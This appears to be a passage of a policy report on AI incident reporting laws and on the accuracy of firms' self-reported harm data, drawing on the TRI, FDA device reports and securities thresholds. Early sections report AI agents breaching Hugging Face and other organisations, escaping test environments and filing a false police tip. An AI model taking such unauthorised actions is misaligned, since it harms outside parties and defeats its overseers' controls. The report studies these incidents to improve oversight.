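OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed. On 21 August 2026 it became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

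OpenAI's proposed amendment defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. The visa applications and the false tip would not, because both went through forms open to the public. The wiki probably would not either, since there is no sign that the agents reached anything confidential. On this reading, the amendment would add one of the four incidents to California's record. The duty to monitor could still matter, because it is aimed at detection, which the existing deadlines do not address.

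State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now says that settling for it was a mistake, according to Pho. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before later signing SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or in which important controls failed, provided that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That describes the Hugging Face breach better than anything in SB 53 does. But the bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something of similar gravity, so OpenAI could still have argued that the breach did not qualify.

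GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, looks at the American state laws and the EU's together. Its diagnosis is that they do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the industry learns from them. The public heard about the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. GovAI infers from this that the reporting rules have important gaps. It makes seven recommendations:

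1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which shield companies from some legal consequences of what they report, to encourage candid and early reports.
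7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure that the rest of the industry hears the lessons.

Extending the reporting rules to near misses and internal use would probably have done the most to make these four incidents reportable. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which spent days dealing with an attacker it could not identify. The recommendations on investigations and shared lessons apply to the EU too. OpenAI notified the authorities there, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

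The federal government responded to Anthropic's incidents rather than OpenAI's. On 9 October a White House task force said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear. The task force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies. President Trump, ABC News reports, had described an agreement the companies signed in September as "morally binding", which falls short of a legal duty to disclose incidents.

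The following week, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a much broader definition than any of the state laws. It covers control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises its operator's policies, controls or security measures. It applies even if nobody outside the company is affected, and it treats near misses as a separate category that companies can also report. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. The false tip is harder to classify because Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. It is therefore debatable whether the model compromised any control.

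### Incidents that nobody found

All of this evidence comes from incidents that came to light, partly by luck. Hugging Face's security team caught the intruder. Outside researchers happened to find the wiki. The Philadelphia police knew nothing about the false tip until Anthropic told them. If the company had not looked, the message would presumably still be in a spam folder.

Anthropic's earlier incidents show how much finding incidents depends on looking for them. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs for signs that its models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. It found three incidents in which the models had hacked outside organisations, according to Inquirer's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*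 describes a wider search that brought the total to four. All four incidents happened before OpenAI's disclosure, and Anthropic might never have found them without it.

Those figures don't give a reliable rate, because Anthropic searched its own records for particular kinds of behaviour, and such a search can miss things. It is also unclear what people noticed at the time. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress asked Anthropic again whether anyone at the company or its testing partner, Irregular, had seen anomalous activity before 23 July. Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question.

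The four cases can therefore show at which step a known incident dropped out of the official record, but not what share of all incidents did so. They probably also overrepresent companies that search their records and publish what they find. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report, and outsiders could not have distinguished it from one whose models had behaved well.

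## How accurate are harm figures that firms report about themselves?

A firm that looks for harm and reports what it finds can still get the figure wrong. Outsiders can't check the reports filed under the new AI laws, because they are confidential. But researchers have compared the TRI with independent measurements, and since 2025 several teams have examined public reports about AI medical devices. The TRI is useful for broad patterns but unreliable for some chemicals and individual plants. The device reports are worse, since many lack basic facts and some are in the wrong category.

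### Testing the TRI

Federal law does not require facilities to measure their releases for the TRI. Those without suitable measurements must make "reasonable estimates", according to the EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process*. Many use emission factors, formulas that predict the average release from an industrial process. A 2021 investigation of the register by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, found that most of these formulas were decades old. The EPA's inspector general had concluded in 2006 that they significantly understated pollution in several industries. EPA staff do query suspicious figures, such as a sudden jump or the same number two years running. But the agency's TRI penalties are almost always for failing to report rather than for reporting a wrong number.

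De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. The comparison covered 12 pollutants, more than 5,000 monitoring stations and the facilities within 50 km of them, according to *Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023). Reported emissions fell by 48% during the 1990s, but the monitors did not always show a similar fall.

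This mismatch does not prove that the reports were wrong, because a monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from plants that don't have to report. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore also examined the reported numbers themselves, using Benford's law. In many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, far more begin with 1 than with 9. The law gives the expected share of numbers whose first digit is d:

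P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

The reason is that pollution, like many other quantities, tends to vary by percentages. A plant's emissions must double to go from 100 pounds to 200, and every figure on the way begins with 1. They need to grow only 11% to go from 900 to 1,000, the range in which figures begin with 9. If plants' emissions are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the share beginning with 1 is log10(2), or 30.1%. People who guess or round numbers often produce a different pattern, such as too many figures that begin with 5.

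De Marchi and Hamilton reasoned that if the monitor readings for a chemical followed this kind of declining pattern, the plants' reports should too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, and the researchers concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these heavily regulated chemicals. Long and colleagues point out that a facility has a motive to under-report, because low figures can help it avoid inspections or penalties. But the digits can't show which plants were wrong, by how much, or whether anyone meant to deceive, because rounding 437 pounds to 500 disturbs the pattern just as fraud does.

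Figures can pass this test and still be wrong. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) examined the total releases of 7,684 sites in areas with declared flood disasters. The totals fitted the law closely, and the paper concludes that the register has no widespread errors or manipulation. That conclusion is too strong, because totals combine many chemicals and can hide bad figures for one of them. Also, if every plant reported exactly half of what it released, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because halving every number leaves their proportions unchanged. The test could therefore miss an emission factor that is too low for a whole industry.

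The same method can show whether reporting improves. In 2001 a new EPA rule lowered the thresholds for reporting lead. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that lead reports fitted Benford's law significantly better afterwards. This puzzled them because the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently fallen. They suggest that the rule's specific requirements led firms to invest in better reporting, and that the public had become more aware of the dangers of lead. They derived this explanation from a model of how firms behave, not from observing firms. Still, the finding is some evidence that reporting can improve without tougher enforcement.

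### Real reductions and missing reports

Companies reported large reductions in the TRI's early years, but critics suspected that many of these did not reflect real cuts in releases. A plant can report a lower figure just by changing how it estimates its releases. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?*, presented a telephone survey of facilities about what had changed. According to the summary of that survey by Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, changes in operations and production levels explained over 90% of the reductions among plants with large changes.

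Most of the decline therefore seems to have been real, but it could reflect lower output rather than cleaner plants. The survey also relied on explanations from the same facilities that had supplied the original figures.

Other plants filed no report. Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, studied such plants in Minnesota in 1991. An undetected violator looks like a plant with nothing to report, so they used a statistical model that separately estimated whether a plant was covered, whether it broke the rule and whether regulators detected the violation. Ignorance of the rule explained violations better than deliberate evasion did. The violators tended to be small plants that released little, and according to Currie and Schmieder, including them made little difference to the TRI totals.

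This finding is less reassuring for AI. A few large plants dominate the TRI's total because it is measured in pounds, but an incident register counts events, and the worst event of the year could be one that a small company didn't report.

Large companies can also under-report. Currie and Schmieder cite a 2007 study by Koehler and Spengler that found systematic under-reporting in the aluminium industry. In 2019 the EPA's inspector general warned that the public would not always get accurate or consistent information about hazardous releases from public sewage treatment works, according to infoDOCKET's *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (2019).

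### Two registers and one Boeing plant

ProPublica found a large error in the opposite direction while mapping cancer risk from industrial air pollution. Boeing's plant in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016, 5,556 in 2017 and about the same in 2018 and 2019. The EPA assumed that roughly a fifth of this was hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer. Those figures made Portland look like one of the worst places in the country for cancer-causing air.

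But none of the 39 people the reporter interviewed, including workers at the plant, knew of any such increase. Boeing had also reported just 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium to Oregon's environmental regulator for 2016. A fifth of the federal figure for that year is about 390 pounds, more than 700 times as much.

Oregon was right. Since 2016, Boeing had based its federal reports on all the chromium materials it bought, forgetting to subtract what stayed on the planes and what its pollution controls captured. Boeing admitted the mistake after ProPublica contacted it, and promised to correct its reports.

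The same company supplied both figures, but only Oregon verified them. The state requires each facility to submit the calculations behind its emissions, and state engineers check them. The EPA had noticed something odd and asked the plant about it, but apparently did not pursue the matter after the plant replied that the data were accurate.

ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that answered, 71% confirmed their figures and 29% found errors. Many of the mistakes were trivial, such as a number in the wrong box. The reporting form also caused some confusion because it combines hexavalent chromium with a type of chromium not known to cause cancer, so a plant that released only the safer type had no way to indicate that.

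The 29% cannot be applied to the whole register, because ProPublica picked facilities with alarming figures, which makes over-reporters more likely to appear in the sample. Ninety-one facilities did not respond, and those that did were checking their own work, so a company that had reported too little could confirm its number. ProPublica's journalists acknowledge that it is far easier to get corrections from companies that over-reported, and that fear of bad publicity may have prompted some revisions. They also cite a 2004 projection by environmental groups that releases of certain carcinogens were four to five times what companies had reported. Companies make errors in both directions, and nobody has established whether they over-report or under-report on balance.

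California's AI law puts officials closer to the EPA's position than to Oregon's, because developers do not have to submit the underlying records with an incident report.

### Reports about AI medical devices

MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public database of medical device reports, is the nearest thing to a mature register of AI incidents. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again, so the duty covers some near misses. Importers and hospitals must also report certain events. Most of the AI devices are specialised tools, such as software that analyses scans, rather than frontier models.

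Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Basic facts were missing more often than in reports about medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
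| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing locations matter especially for AI, because a model that works well on one hospital's patients may work badly on another's.

A blood glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes together accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues warn that these products are not necessarily the most dangerous, because their makers may just be more diligent about reporting and nobody knows how often people used each device. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

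Some reports were also in the wrong category. Only two described a death, and neither indicated that the device was responsible. Another recorded an injury after a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient, but the manufacturer's investigation blamed a human analyst, not the software. Uncertainty about responsibility seems to have led companies to over-report here, the opposite of what Babic and colleagues had thought might happen. They recommend independent investigations of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report.

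Even a perfectly completed form would miss some failures. Suppose a device estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, but only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single prediction proves it, since a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Somebody would find the error only by comparing the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group. Doctors may also ignore a tool that doesn't help them, and nobody would report that.

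Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One device shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before the maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed. The device's current owner says there is no credible evidence that it did.

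The number of reports can't settle that dispute, because surgeons may have used the device more and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. The FDA also received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed an abnormal rhythm or pause in only one case. It declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders have no good way to check its count.

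The categories also fit software poorly. In FDA counts for June to October 2026, which include all medical devices, the code for a computer software problem appears 10,231 times and the code for having no appropriate term appears 13,293 times. The FDA warns users to "assume all results are unvalidated".

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries, and compared the two sets of records.

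| Where the device appeared | Devices | Of which recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | 16 | 8 |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Of the 77 devices that appeared in at least one record, 61 appeared in only one. This is partly because European safety notices describe corrective action by manufacturers, while MAUDE describes individual events, and some of the devices may not have been on sale in Europe. It is harder to explain why about half of the recalled devices appeared in neither record when their problems were serious enough for a recall, though matching devices by name may have missed some entries.

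Many events probably never reach a register because nobody reports them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys of health professionals. About 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a medical device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The results varied widely between surveys, so the averages are rough.

### What could act as the air monitor for AI?

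De Marchi and Hamilton could test companies' reports because the EPA's monitors recorded pollution whether or not a plant reported it. AI has no equivalent monitors, but several other sources could partly check what companies report.

Victims are independent of the developer and often notice harm first, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's models broke in. But a victim may not know that AI was involved, or whose AI it was. Outside researchers can find incidents that leave public traces, such as the thousands of posts on the German wiki, but they can't see what happens inside a company or in a private conversation.

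Developers' logs contain far more detail. Anthropic found several break-ins by its models only when it reviewed old records. But the developer controls its logs and may delete them, so GovAI wants rules on what data developers must preserve. Logs also record only what the model did, so if a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a double dose, the log won't show whether the customer took it.

An independent auditor could combine these sources. Suppose the auditor uses the logs to confirm 40 harms from victims' complaints about one developer, and finds that the developer had reported 10 of them. This suggests that the developer detects, judges reportable and files about a quarter of such harms, which is an estimate of d × j × f in the formula from the first section. The estimate would apply only to harms that victims notice and complain about, which are probably also easier for the developer to find.

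Auditors could also read a random sample of logs, but this works only for common harms. If the pharmacy's chatbot has 10 million conversations a year and gives a wrong dose in one of every thousand, a random sample of 10,000 should contain about ten wrong doses. If models escape from a test environment in three out of 10 million runs, a random sample of 10,000 runs will almost certainly contain no escapes. To find rare events, auditors would have to start from alerts, complaints and targeted searches.

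The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would come closer to Oregon's method if auditors also had to check filed reports against complaints and logs.

Some independent monitoring of medical AI may be coming. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to monitor devices that use generative AI once they are on the market. ECRI, a non-profit, has extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI and begun receiving reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, says ECRI also has an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time, but he gave no timetable and named no hospitals. Measuring performance across many patients could reveal that the device in the example above is badly calibrated, which individual reports would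 miss.

### Why use a flawed register?

Defenders of the TRI accept that it contains errors but argue that it is still the best place to start. Five of the expert descriptions ProPublica collected used the phrase "the best available data". Craig Johnston, a law professor and former EPA lawyer, told ProPublica that the register may not be accurate in every case but is much better than nothing. ProPublica used it to identify more than a thousand possible hot spots that deserved closer investigation.

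Health research supports this view. Currie and Schmieder matched TRI releases to births and infant deaths in large US counties. Chemicals thought to harm development had much larger estimated effects on babies than other toxic chemicals. Releases that didn't go up a smokestack, and so stayed closer to the ground nearby, had larger effects than smokestack releases. This pattern would be hard to explain if the reported figures were mostly noise, because random errors usually weaken a relationship instead of creating one. Consistent under-reporting, however, would inflate the estimated harm per pound. If every plant reported half its releases, each reported pound would seem twice as harmful as a real one. Researchers still use the register despite its faults. *The Hidden Toll of Airborne Lead* (Clay, Severnini and Wang, 2025) uses TRI figures for lead, one of the chemicals that failed the Benford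 test, to help estimate how lead in the air affects infant mortality.

This defence is persuasive for a register whose individual entries are public. ProPublica could correct Boeing's figure because it could see the name of the plant, compare the federal figure with Oregon's and call the company. Babic and colleagues could spot the misclassified deaths because they could read the reports. Outsiders won't be able to make such checks on California's anonymised yearly totals, so an error like Boeing's could stay in them indefinitely unless officials find it.

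## What do size and severity thresholds leave out?

Most disclosure laws exempt small firms and minor events, so even accurate reports can add up to a misleading record. In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) found that up to 40% of the observed decline in Massachusetts's reported toxic releases may have come from plants that fell below the reporting threshold. Rankings that sort plants into four equal groups by reported releases may be wrong up to 45% of the time.

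An invented plant, subject to the TRI's usual threshold of 25,000 pounds processed in a year, illustrates the problem.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pounds processed | 26,000 | 24,000 | −8% |
| Pounds released | 2,000 | 1,900 | −5% |
| Pounds in the register | 2,000 | No report | −100% |

The threshold depends on how much the plant handles, but the register lists how much it releases. A small cut in the amount handled can therefore remove all of the plant's releases from the register. A neighbour that processes 30,000 pounds and releases only 300 would then look dirtier.

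### How Massachusetts made the gap measurable

When a plant stops reporting a chemical, researchers usually can't tell whether it has stopped using the chemical or only dropped below the reporting threshold. A 1989 Massachusetts law provided more information by requiring plants to report how much of each chemical they used as well as how much they released. The form also had an optional question about why a plant no longer reported a chemical.

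Between 1990 and 1999, plants stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times. They gave a reason in about a third of these cases. In two-thirds of those, the plant said it still used the chemical, but less than the threshold amount. In about a fifth, it said it had stopped using the chemical or had switched to something else. For the plants that gave no reason, Bennear predicted one, largely from how close each plant had been to the threshold.

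That left the question of how much these plants went on releasing. The estimate of the overall decline depends heavily on the assumption:

| Assumption about plants that fell below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 |
|---|---|
| They released nothing (how readers usually treat the register) | 54% |
| Their releases shrank at the average rate | 36% |
| They went on releasing the last amount they reported | 31% |

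The 40% figure comes from the last row, so it is an upper limit. That limit dropped to about 15% when Bennear counted only the plants that had answered the question. Releases fell under every assumption, so the improvement was real but probably smaller than it looked.

The rankings were less accurate, and a bad ranking was much more reliable than a good one. On the most pessimistic assumption, about two-thirds of the plants in the cleanest group belonged in a dirtier one, but only about a quarter of those in the dirtiest group belonged in a cleaner one.

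Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project, warn that similar thresholds could distort other registers, including the national one. But the 40% figure should not be applied outside Massachusetts, because plants there reported average releases of about 23,000 pounds, against 166,000 elsewhere, and the state was pushing them to use less.

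### Do firms stay small on purpose?

The plants may be responding strategically, as Stavins and Miller say, but a plant can also fall below a threshold because business is slow or because it has found a way to use less of the chemical. US securities law offers a better test of motive.

After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Its most expensive provision for small companies requires them to hire an outside auditor to vouch for their internal controls over financial reporting. Companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million were exempt, temporarily at first and permanently from 2010. They also had more time to file their reports.

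Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared exempt companies with others of fairly similar size that had already crossed the $75 million threshold. The second group is a useful comparison because its companies could not easily go back, and so had little reason to hold down their float. In a 2008 draft, they used difference-in-differences to estimate that the act made exempt companies about 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float under $75 million the following year.

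These companies invested less than the comparison group, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also reported more bad news and lower earnings in the quarter that ended on the day the float was measured. Some of this was only a matter of timing, but investing less to avoid an audit is a change to the business itself.

### Measuring bunching

Another approach is to look for bunching, an unusual cluster of firms just below a threshold. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, took these steps:

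1. Extract each company's public float from its annual reports for 1993 to 2015.
2. Count the companies in each $1 million band from $50 million to $150 million.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold, leaving out those from $66 million to $83 million. The curve gives the number of companies to expect in the gap if the threshold had no effect.
4. Subtract the expected number from the actual number.

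For 2003 to 2015, the curve predicted 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million, counting each company once a year. There were 1,272, an excess of 151. Dividing the excess by the average number expected in each of the nine bands gives the size of the response:

151 ÷ (1,121 ÷ 9) ≈ 1.2

If every company near the line responded to it, the bunching would mean that companies were willing to shrink their float by up to about $1.2 million to stay below, which Dharmapala considers modest. There was no detectable bunching before the act and almost none after 2009. Of the 151 excess observations, 146 date from 2003 to 2009.

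Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found bunching at the $25 million, $75 million and $700 million thresholds. In a 2022 version, they calculated that a company with a natural float of about $95 million would be equally willing to comply or to shrink below the $75 million line. That is a reduction of $20 million, far larger than Dharmapala's estimate of $1.2 million.

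Much of this difference comes from method. Ewens and colleagues used only the years 2003 to 2007 for this threshold, when bunching was strongest. They based the expected distribution on the years before the threshold existed, while Dharmapala's main estimate uses a curve fitted to the same years. They also allowed for companies that can't control their float precisely, because share prices move, and for companies that can't respond at all. If only some companies can respond, those companies must respond more strongly to produce the same cluster.

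The deeper disagreement is about whether bunching can be used to measure what a rule costs. Ewens and colleagues reason that a company will distort its finances to avoid a rule only if doing so costs less than complying, so the two costs must be equal for a company that is indifferent between them. They assume that companies shrink their float by carrying too much debt, and they calculate the cost of this excess debt as $122,000 a year for the company at the $75 million line. They put the total cost of the disclosure and governance rules they studied at 4.1% of the median public company's market value.

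Dharmapala objects that nobody can directly observe what it costs a company to hold down its float. If few companies bunch, it could be because the rule costs them little or because avoiding it costs too much. Dharmapala also criticises an earlier version of the rival study for assuming that companies hold down their float only by using debt. Ewens and colleagues found that companies near the line took on more debt but did not change their investment or insiders' share of ownership, while Gao and colleagues found changes in both. If Gao and colleagues are right, a calculation based on debt leaves out part of the cost of avoidance.

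All three studies found that companies avoided crossing the threshold in the early years, and we give that finding more weight than any of the dollar figures. The reason avoidance faded is less clear. Dharmapala suggests that compliance may have become cheaper as companies and auditors gained experience, or that companies worried less about future rules once the exemption was permanent. Ewens told Columbia Business School that managing a float takes time and energy, and that a growing company will eventually cross the threshold.

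### Could AI developers do the same?

Bunching is more likely just below the computing threshold in the American AI laws than just below the revenue threshold, because the computing threshold is easier to avoid. A developer that planned to use 1.02 × 10^26 operations could cut its training by 2% and escape the definition of a frontier developer, probably with little loss of capability. Turning away customers to keep revenue below $500 million would be a very expensive way to avoid publishing a safety framework. The companies with the most powerful models are unlikely to stay under either threshold, so any bunching would probably be among the developers just behind them.

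The securities studies can't show whether AI developers deliberately stay below the legal threshold. Dharmapala's method would be of little help because it needs far more observations than AI development can supply. Dharmapala collected about 161,000 observations and still considered the dataset smaller than ideal, whereas few companies train models anywhere near 10^26 operations. Developers don't always publish how much computing they use, and one model just below the threshold wouldn't prove that its developer was avoiding the law. Internal plans that mentioned the threshold would be much better evidence.

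### Firms below the line

Most of the AI companies outside these laws have no need to avoid them. A company that builds an agent on another company's model has trained nothing close to the computing threshold. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, which announces their Citizens and Technology Lab memo on New York's law, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that thresholds based on computing can't account for agents. Much of an agent's danger comes from what it has permission to do. A model that can only answer questions about invoices is safer than the same model with permission to pay them, even though the computing used in training is the same. Matias and Zhang would instead judge risk by an agent's autonomy, setting and tools.

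AI agents have spread quickly. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the agents that people downloaded were designed to work in unconstrained environments. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. We can't tell from this demonstration how often criminals do the same.

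Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a different gap. The developer of such a model may well be above the computing threshold and have a duty to report. But if a fraudster runs the model on a private server, the developer has no logs to check and will probably never hear of the fraud. In the formula from the first section, this lowers d, the share of harms that the firm detects. Exempting the maker of an agent tool lowers c, the share of harms that involve covered firms. Lowering the computing threshold would raise c but not d. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, which could include companies that host open models or build products on them.

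A fixed computing threshold may also cover less over time. As training becomes more efficient, developers can match the abilities of today's frontier models with less computing, and some of the newer models will fall below 10^26 operations even if nobody is trying to evade the law. Under the revenue threshold, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales counts as small.

### Harms below the line

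The American laws also leave out most of the harm that AI does in everyday life, partly because each event is too small and partly because it is the wrong kind. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it injures even one person, but if a teenager injures himself after a chatbot encourages him to, the developer has not obviously lost control of the model. A lender's model that turns down applicants because of their race would not qualify either, because it injures nobody physically. CalMatters reports critics' complaints that California's definition of catastrophic risk omits disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage, and that the law does not cover systems that governments use to score people or flag them for fraud.

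California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, so it leaves out small harms even when they add up to more than that. If criminals used a model to commit 20,000 frauds that cost their victims an average of $60,000, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but none of the frauds would count.

Under the EU's broader definitions, the chatbot that encouraged self-harm could appear in the AI Office's confidential files and be absent from California's.

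A high severity threshold also makes an empty record hard to interpret. California's first yearly summary could contain no incidents at all. Suppose that critical safety incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, and that developers report every one. The chance of a year without any is

P(0) = e^(−λ)

If critical incidents averaged two a year, about one year in seven would have none. If they averaged three, the chance of a year with none would be 5%. So even if reporting were perfect, one year without a critical incident would not rule out an average of two or three a year.

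### Why have thresholds at all?

The strongest evidence for thresholds comes from the EPA's 2001 rule on lead, which cut the reporting threshold to 100 pounds. The number of facilities reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, while reported releases rose from 374 million to 443 million pounds. Facilities that had not reported lead the year before accounted for about 33.5 million pounds, or less than 8% of the new total. The EPA had estimated that the rule would cost $80 million in its first year.

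Whether that was worth it depends on where the lead went, because a small release beside a school may matter more than a large one at a remote mine. The Mercatus Center's *TRI Reporting of Lead and Lead Compounds* had objected to the proposal because the EPA had not analysed how much of the releases each possible threshold would capture, or how much risk those releases posed. We think that is the right analysis to ask for. Legislators can't yet do it for AI, because they have no count of the harm that exempt companies cause.

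Compliance also costs small firms more relative to their size. Ewens and colleagues used a survey by the securities regulator to estimate the cost of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on internal controls. They estimated that this cost rises with a company's float raised to the power of 0.456, so a company with ten times the float would pay only about three times as much. Dharmapala notes that a well-designed system may still include sharp thresholds to limit administrative costs, despite the distortions they cause.

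Thresholds also let officials concentrate on serious incidents, since an office that received a report of every mistaken refund might overlook the theft of a model's weights. The computing threshold suits legislators' purpose because the most capable models are probably the most likely to help someone make a biological weapon. But it would be a mistake to treat the resulting record of potential catastrophes as a record of AI harm in general.

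States could estimate the gaps more easily with two inexpensive additions. They could copy the Massachusetts question and ask any developer that drops below a threshold to explain why, and they could send a short yearly questionnaire to a random sample of exempt companies. Neither would catch every harm, but officials would learn something from both about the firms they currently can't see.

### Counting near misses

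The American state laws leave out near misses, except for some cases of deception, even though a near miss can reveal the same weakness as a disaster. If a model escapes its test environment and an engineer happens to notice within a minute, the safeguards have failed just as badly as if nobody had noticed.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for reports of AI incidents. ARI, the advocacy group behind the memo, says the hub would also accept reports of hazards that are likely to cause harm but have not yet done so. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that companies should have to report serious events because they might otherwise be reluctant to disclose them. The same reasoning supports mandatory reports of serious near misses, which are easier to hide because there is no victim to complain.

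Near misses also happen more often than disasters, so trends in them show up sooner. Suppose there are 300 near misses a year and one disaster for every 300 near misses, and better safeguards then halve both. Near misses would fall to 150. Random variation in a count of 300 is typically only about 17 either way, so the improvement would be unmistakable within a year. Disasters would fall from an average of one a year to one every two years, which would raise the chance of a year without any from 37% to 61%. An analyst who saw only the disasters might need decades to be confident that anything had changed.

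Near-miss reports can show whether the risk of disaster is changing only if the same share of near misses turns into disasters each year, and if companies look equally hard for near misses and stay equally willing to report them. That willingness is easily lost, which is one reason aviation has a confidential reporting system.

The effect of a near-miss rule also depends on how the law defines a near miss. An AI law could borrow the American test for medical devices, which covers malfunctions likely to cause death or serious injury if they happen again. That would exclude many trivial errors. But if a state added near misses to its existing list of critical safety incidents, the new category would have the same high severity threshold as the old ones. Anthropic's false police tip would still not be reportable, because it never came close to killing anyone. Whether the breach of Hugging Face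 was reportable would still be debatable, because officials would have to decide how close it came to a catastrophe.

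## Does harm move to where it need not be reported?

A company can keep a harmful activity out of a register without shrinking below a threshold, by moving the activity to another plant, supplier or country that the reporting duty does not cover. This is called leakage. Studies of pollution have found signs of it, though the amounts are uncertain, and studies of finance have found companies that left the disclosure system altogether. AI companies have similar opportunities, but there is no public evidence that any has moved an activity to avoid reporting it.

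### Power plants with the same owner

The most detailed evidence comes from American power plants. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) followed 2,055 coal, oil and gas plants from 2004 to 2018. The government already held figures for plants of every size, so the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP) mainly made the large plants' emissions much easier to find and compare.

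The study measures each plant's emission rate, meaning the carbon dioxide it emits for each megawatt-hour of electricity. It makes three comparisons:

| Group affected by the rule | Comparison group | Relative change in emission rate from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that had to report | Exempt plants | 7% lower |
| Exempt plants whose owner also had a covered plant | Exempt plants whose owner had no covered plant | 25% to 56% higher |
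| Companies with at least one covered plant | Companies with none | No significant change |

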